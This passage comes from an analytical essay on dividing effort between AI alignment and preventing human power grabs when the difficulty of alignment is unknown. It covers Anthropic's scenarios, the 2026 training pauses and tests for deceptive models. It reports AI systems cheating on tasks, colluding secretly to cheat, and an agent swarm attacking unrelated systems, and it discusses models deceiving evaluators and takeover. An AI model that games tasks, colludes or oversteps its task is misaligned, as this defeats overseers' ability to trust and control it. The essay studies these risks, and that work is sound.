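On these figures, power centralisation and misalignment are about equally dangerous over five years, and practical efforts would reduce them by similar amounts. That fits the Summit attendees' view that human takeover deserves more than the small share of effort it now gets. But "catastrophe" covered anything from $100 billion in losses to permanent authoritarian rule, and experts may have imagined very different efforts to prevent it. The estimates also stop in 2030, before many people expect superintelligence to arrive.

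Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth of the 24 risks by expected severity. Concern does not simply follow estimated severity, though part of the gap may arise because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field.

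### Why priorities moved

In a May 2026 post, Hutchinson tries to explain why people who care about the very long run have shifted their focus from extinction towards dangers such as extreme power concentration. After discussing the shift with others, she identifies three changes in the world.

Alignment looks more promising than some people expected. Ten years ago, it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Models can now work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. When their aims differ from ours, the difference is often easy to understand. For example, a model may cheat to finish a task. More people also work on alignment than before, so each additional person may add less.

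AI progress has been continuous and moderately fast. If AI had gone from nearly useless to superintelligent within days, nobody would have had much time to control or exploit it. Very slow progress would have given governments time to adapt. At the present pace, a few people have time to see how useful controlling superintelligence would be, and to plan for it, before institutions can respond.

The American federal government also looks worse than people might have expected at this stage. It seems unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers. Hutchinson mentions that AI company leaders may be more interested in power than expected, but finds this less convincing.

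Only the first of these changes is mainly about how hard alignment is, and it is less reassuring than it sounds, since a model can understand what people want without pursuing it. If greater optimism about alignment were the main cause, risk estimates should have fallen. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an older survey of safety and strategy researchers, found medians of 20% and 30% on two questions about AI. The Summit survey's median was 25% for all causes combined. The groups and questions differ too much to establish a trend, but concern does not appear to have collapsed. Both the Summit survey and Hutchinson's post came before OpenAI revealed in August that its AI systems had been secretly cooperating to cheat.

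The other two changes make human takeover more likely or more urgent, however hard alignment is. Someone could accept both, keep the same estimate of p, and still switch from alignment work to preventing coups.

Hutchinson is wary of the shift because it also has social causes, which could change people's minds without giving them better reasons:

- The turnover on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power in AI companies vivid, even to people who should already have expected it.
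- Growing political division in the United States made protecting democracy feel more urgent.
- As AI became a mainstream subject, the coalition working on it came to include many people who do not share a concern for the very distant future. More of them find power concentration plausible than extinction, so emphasising it helps to keep the coalition together, and people may do this without noticing.

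Commenters on her post suggested other reasons for the shift. One thought the focus on extinction two or three years earlier had been unusual, so part of the shift was a return to older interests. Another pointed to the argument that humanity could survive and still miss most of the value it might achieve. Hutchinson replied that this argument had been around since the late 2010s. She thought more people might have read it by now, but that anyone who already knew it should change their mind less than if there were new evidence about alignment.

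She still doubts that the two kinds of risk are equally important, mainly because she expects most attempts to shape the distant future to have no lasting effect. She is inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than she used to, but worries that she is partly deferring to the mood around her without fully understanding the reasons for it.

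## Dividing effort while the difficulty of alignment is unknown

Two people may both put p, the probability of misaligned takeover, at 50% for different reasons. One may think a little more work could decide whether alignment succeeds. The other may think alignment either takes almost no work or is nearly hopeless, without knowing which. They have reason to work on different problems, but their answers would be identical in a survey that records only p.

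### When 50% is an average

Suppose the first person is confident that p is 50%, while the second thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or 98%. On the logistic curve used earlier, a year of alignment work lowers p by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0196 when p is 2% or 98%. The second person therefore expects a year of alignment work to lower p by about one-thirteenth as much as the first person expects.

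The expected value of preparation is the same for both, because it depends only on the average chance that humans keep control. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before and gives the gains from a year of each kind of work, in thousandths of the value of the best feasible future.

| Belief about p | Gain from preparation | Gain from alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
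| 2% (alignment nearly free) | 9.8 | 0.39 |
| 98% (alignment nearly hopeless) | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Even odds of 2% and 98% | 5.0 | 0.39 |

For the second person, 98% of the value of preparation comes from the case where alignment takes almost no effort. They would do best to prepare specifically for that case, in which powerful AI reliably obeys somebody.

In the hopeless case, political work towards a halt could do more than technical research, as in the earlier example.

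It is less clear that anyone should hold such divided beliefs. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) also uses the idea of an unknown threshold of effort, as the logistic curve does. When people don't know the threshold even to within a factor of ten, their beliefs about it usually form a smooth curve with one peak, unless they have distinct ideas of how somebody might complete the task.

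Alignment may be an exception of this kind. Garriga-Alonso expects ordinary training, with each model supervising the next, to be enough. MIRI thinks the field is nowhere near a solution. Someone who finds both views plausible, and anything in between unlikely, will have a probability distribution over alignment's difficulty with two peaks.

Even a little credence in intermediate values of p matters a good deal, though. Suppose the second person moves 10% of their credence to a p of 50% and splits the rest evenly between 2% and 98%. Alignment work becomes more than twice as effective, and almost 60% of its value comes from the new middle case. An alignment researcher with two-peaked beliefs should therefore look for projects that would help if alignment turned out moderately hard, even if they think that unlikely.

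### Working on the worlds people can still win

Some people who think alignment is probably hopeless work as if it were easier, since nothing they do would matter otherwise. There is a sensible version of this advice. To value a plan, one multiplies the probability of each possible world by what the plan would achieve there, then adds up the results:

value of a plan = sum over worlds of (probability of the world × gain in that world)

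Someone who gives the hopeless case an 80% chance and the easy case 20% has an average p of about 79%. If they put that average into the model, preparation does about 0.6 times as much good as alignment work. If they instead consider the two cases separately, preparation does 5.4 times as much good, and over 90% of its value comes from the easy case. So a person can be right to put most of their effort into preparing for the easy case even when they think it is the less likely one.

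This person has not deceived themselves, because they still believe that alignment is probably hopeless. In 2022, Yudkowsky warned about people who lose track of what they have assumed. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact that they think would doom them, they assume that it is false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy, a 20% chance that a careful company will win the race and a 20% chance that governments will cooperate. If the three are independent, someone who assumes all of them is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. Yudkowsky thought that an argument from expected value could justify at most one such assumption.

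He also thought that desperate schemes usually do harm. The formula accounts for this harm by including the worlds where the convenient assumption is false. A plan that gains 5 units in a world with a 20% chance and loses 2 units in all others has an expected value of −0.6.

The LessWrong post *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* led to a discussion of one such plan. Its author thinks humanity is probably doomed if AI arrives soon, improves suddenly and is not aligned by default. People who focus on that combination may want a single trustworthy project to win the race, an idea the author blames for the founding of OpenAI. If any of the three assumptions is false, the author expects more cooperative plans to work better and do less damage when they fail.

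Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replies to Yudkowsky. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still save a losing player. Ladish recommends looking for real ways to win, such as alignment methods that might work or policies that would give researchers more time, but not betting everything on one unlikely scheme. In practice, this is close to Yudkowsky's advice to improve humanity's position so that it can benefit from a lucky surprise. They differ mainly in that Yudkowsky worries more that hope will distort people's judgment, while Ladish worries more that people will stop looking for ways to win.

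The formula can also favour the hard case. A researcher with a workable plan for very hard alignment could use it to justify staying on that plan, even if the chance of success were small.

### Staying on alignment for the last 1%

Optimists can make the opposite mistake. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure that developers would solve alignment by default. People kept telling him that he could not be more than 99% sure and should keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%.

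A 1% chance of losing the future is still an enormous problem. But if the risk from misalignment really is that small, alignment researchers' top priority has arguably become 100 times less important, and people should notice this. Other problems are enormous too. If there is a 5% chance that a small group seizes permanent power, the stakes of a 1% risk are no reason to put alignment first.

At a p of 1%, as in the earlier logistic example, preparation does 50 times as much good as alignment work. A better reason to stay on alignment is that the researcher's estimate might be wrong. If he thinks p has a 90% chance of being 1% and a 10% chance of being 50%, alignment work is more than three times as effective as it would be if p were certainly 1%. Preparation then still does 14 times as much good as alignment work, instead of 50.

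A reader of the post objected that few researchers expect alignment by default and that nobody knows how hard alignment is. The author agreed that people should be less certain than their personal impressions suggest, but concluded that this uncertainty is a reason to divide effort across the possibilities, with a solid share going to the case where alignment is easy.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

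Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was an early attempt by an AI company to plan for several levels of alignment difficulty. It divides the range of difficulty, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with misuse, automation and shifts in power |
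| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but focused work can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI much more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods fail, and sound the alarm |

For a scenario slightly less severe than the pessimistic one, the company suggested halting AI progress and directing research towards safety in the meantime. It expected its own research to have the most effect in the intermediate scenario, for the same reason that work achieves the most in the middle of the logistic curve.

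Anthropic called its approach a portfolio, although most of it was alignment research. One part developed methods of training AI to behave better, and another tested whether those methods worked. If alignment is easy, the new methods may be enough. If it is nearly impossible, the tests become more important, because people would need very strong evidence to justify halting AI development. Anthropic discussed preparing for the arrival of advanced AI mostly in its optimistic scenario, where it expected structural risks to be among the largest remaining dangers.

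The portfolio also included building some of the world's most capable models so that researchers could study them. This helps in the intermediate scenario, but in the pessimistic one it brings dangerous AI closer, a trade-off Anthropic acknowledged. A company that plans for all three scenarios can therefore still make choices that suit mainly one of them.

Anthropic said it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had enough evidence otherwise. It also expected to move resources quickly as it learned more. In 2026, it acted partly in line with this approach.

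In June, Anthropic published a report on AI that helps to build its own successors. The report warned that the next breakthrough could be about two years away, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. After a series of incidents with AI systems, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training.

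In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026, he thought models had become very informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

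Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up its network). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

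These steps fit the intermediate scenario, but they include some of the alarm-raising planned for the pessimistic one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and says the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

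*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Anthropic aims to lead the industry so that competitors copy its safety practices, but they also copy its pursuit of superintelligence. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if good practices can make the risk small. If alignment is much harder than that, Anthropic is encouraging a race in which even the safest company is not safe enough.

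Readers also questioned how much the delay itself showed about Anthropic's priorities. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one person wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Amodei considers six weeks substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The transfer of staff is perhaps better evidence of a change in priorities, because those people would otherwise have worked on more capable models.

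A third commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping would lower the chance by 20 percentage points. The argument holds only if Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals. Every company in a race can believe that about itself, in which case none will stop.

### Caution or competition

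Anthropic's choice is an example of a conflict that Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described in 2022 in an appendix to *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. He wrote that most ways of helping responsible people build advanced AI first also speed up development and intensify the race. But with most ways of encouraging caution, responsible developers may slow down and lose to someone worse, because they are the most likely to listen.

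What funders should support depends on how hard alignment is. If it requires what Karnofsky calls "heroic coordination", they could spend heavily on persuading people of the danger. If it doesn't, they could help the companies and countries most likely to use AI wisely. If alignment is hopeless only for systems built with today's methods, they could support other ways of building AI.

MIRI chose caution, and by 2024 it had shifted its priority from technical alignment research to policy, communications and governance research, in pursuit of the halt described earlier. Amodei is trying to stay near the front while also asking governments to slow everyone down.

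Suppose that alignment is either almost effortless or nearly hopeless, as before, and that the two cases are equally likely. Values are on the usual scale, where 1 is the best feasible future. Caution does some harm in the easy case, because less responsible developers get ahead, but in the hopeless case it gives humanity a fair chance of surviving.

| Strategy | Alignment nearly free | Alignment nearly hopeless | Average |
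|---|---|---|---|
| Help responsible developers lead | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Urge caution | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Find out first, then choose | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.345 |

With these invented figures, caution is better whenever the chance that alignment is hopeless exceeds about 32%. A person can therefore prefer caution without thinking that alignment is probably hopeless.

The last row shows why Karnofsky wanted research into how difficult alignment is. Learning the difficulty in time would be worth 0.045 more than choosing caution without knowing it. In this two-peaked case, a year of ordinary alignment work is worth about 0.0004. Research into difficulty would match that if it made decision-makers just under one percentage point more likely to learn the difficulty and act on it. To match a year of preparation, worth 0.005, it would have to make them 11 points more likely to do so.

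That is a lot to expect from a year of research. Even if it found the answer, AI companies would have to believe unwelcome evidence, and governments would have to act on it before a takeover became possible. A wrong answer could be worse than none if it led people to believe that alignment was easy when it was not.

Still, this work was very neglected when Karnofsky wrote. He knew of fewer than ten people trying to produce research that would substantially change readers' minds about the difficulty of alignment. He expected the question to become clearer as AI improved, but thought it could stay ambiguous for a long time.

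### Which results would change priorities

Karnofsky was troubled that he could not easily describe even an imaginary experiment that would make him confident an AI was safe, or greatly change his view of how difficult alignment is. He suggested starting with a bad experiment and improving it. For example, researchers could train a model on quick human ratings of how helpful, honest and harmless its answers are. People with more time would then check whether the answers deserved those ratings. If the answers did, that would be some evidence that the model had learned to be honest and not merely to impress hurried raters.

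An obvious flaw is that a model much more capable than people might fool the careful raters too. Researchers would have to revise the experiment to address this and any further flaws until optimists and pessimists agreed in advance on what the results would mean. If nobody could run the experiment yet, forecasters could at least predict its outcome. Karnofsky also wondered whether someone could define a result clearly enough to offer a billion-dollar prize for it.

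Good behaviour on tests may be weak evidence of how difficult alignment is. In 2023, Anthropic expected that its research might eventually produce models that passed even very hard tests. Such a result could mean that alignment was easy, or that a model had learned to deceive everybody, which is one of the most pessimistic possibilities.

Suppose an honest model passes a test 99% of the time and a deceptive one passes 90% of the time. Someone who starts with even odds and sees a pass should be only 52% confident that the model is honest. A test that examined the model's internal workings might catch deception more often, and Anthropic hoped that interpretability, the study of those workings, could eventually provide one. If honest models still passed this second test 99% of the time but deceptive ones passed only 20% of the time, a pass would raise confidence that the model is honest from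 50% to 83%, and a failure would lower it to about 1%.

The results most likely to change priorities are those that easy and hard alignment predict differently:

- Researchers plant hidden aims in models, and their methods find nearly all of them. The same methods find nothing in ordinary models, even as those models become more capable. Alignment then looks easier, which favours preparation.
- Training removes the bad behaviour that people can see, but tests of a model's internal workings show that the aims behind it remain. Alignment then looks harder, which favours restraint and, if p seems very high, backup plans.
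- Each new model needs more safety work than the last, but the work keeps succeeding. This points to the intermediate scenario and favours alignment research.

Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Success in aligning weaker models can therefore be evidence that alignment is easy, but it can't prove it.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) gives an economic model in which someone thinks of approaches to a problem and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. If an approach has not worked, it may be a bad approach, or the problem may be hard and the approach may need more time. The best strategy in this model moves back and forth between new approaches and old ones. By this reasoning, twenty years without a solution from one group should make people more pessimistic about both that group's methods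 and alignment itself.

### Reasons to spread effort

Individuals and funders who can't wait for better evidence still have to choose where to put their effort, but uncertainty alone does not require them to spread it. If one project has the highest expected value, and one more year of work would not change that, the year should go to that project. The case for spreading effort depends on how the value of additional work on a project changes as more people join it.

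*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a reason to expect the logarithmic returns described earlier. Suppose that the effort needed to solve a problem could lie anywhere between x and y, with every doubling in that range equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of success by the time people have spent an effort of z is then

log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

If alignment could take anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, each doubling of total effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. If alignment might be impossible, the gain is that figure multiplied by the chance that it is possible.

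Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends this to fields made up of many separate problems. Funders use similar rules. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* quotes Open Philanthropy as treating returns to its grants as logarithmic by default.

With returns like these, a field should divide its people in proportion to how much good a doubling of effort would do in each area. Suppose that doubling the effort on alignment would do three times as much good as doubling the effort on preventing coups, averaged over every possible level of alignment difficulty. Then about 790 of 1,050 people should work on alignment and 260 on preventing coups. If 1,000 people actually work on alignment and 50 on preventing coups, as in the earlier estimates, the next person would do nearly seven times as much good by working on preventing coups as by working on alignment.

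Averaging across scenarios means the field does not have to decide which one it is in, even though alignment work might be worth ten times as much as coup prevention in one scenario and very little in another. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds that, among problems people usually analyse, tractability differs by a factor of only 100 to 1,000. On 80,000 Hours' scale, neglectedness can differ by a factor of a million. If so, how few people work on a problem is often a better guide to where the next person should go than a guess about its tractability.

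Some work does not have smoothly diminishing returns. If part of a task takes a large and predictable amount of effort, the task cannot succeed until people have put in that effort. A campaign for an international treaty may need lawyers, diplomats and verification experts before it can achieve anything. Ten campaigns that each have a tenth of the necessary staff could all fail where one fully staffed campaign would have succeeded, so a small group may do better to concentrate on a single goal.

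People's skills also limit how easily they can switch between areas. Someone who studies the internal workings of AI models may be a poor diplomat, and the large differences in personal fit described earlier can easily outweigh a sevenfold difference between areas. So some people would still work on alignment even if they think it is probably easy, and others would still work on preparation even if they think alignment is probably hard.

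Some measures are useful in every scenario. Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The evaluators could report signs that alignment is hard, and if it turned out to be easy, they could check whether a company was keeping its promises. Better security for model weights helps against both thieves and careless rivals, as in the earlier comparison of human and AI takeover.

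A measure can be useful at every level of difficulty and still not be the best choice, though. One measure might gain 3 units (in thousandths, as before) whether alignment is nearly free or nearly hopeless, while preparation gains 9.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, preparation is better, with an average gain of 5. The steadier measure is better only if the chance of easy alignment is below about 29%. It appeals most to people who are too unsure of their probabilities to say whether that chance is above or below 29%.

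One person can usually do the most good by specialising, even when the field as a whole should spread out. But if many people follow the same advice at the same time, too many can switch. In the example above, about 210 people would need to move from alignment to coup prevention. If 300 read the same argument and all moved, the next person would do about 50% more good in alignment than in coup prevention. A researcher should therefore find out who else is planning to move before changing fields. Funders can correct the balance more easily, because they can see many people's plans and pay for work that has become unfashionable.
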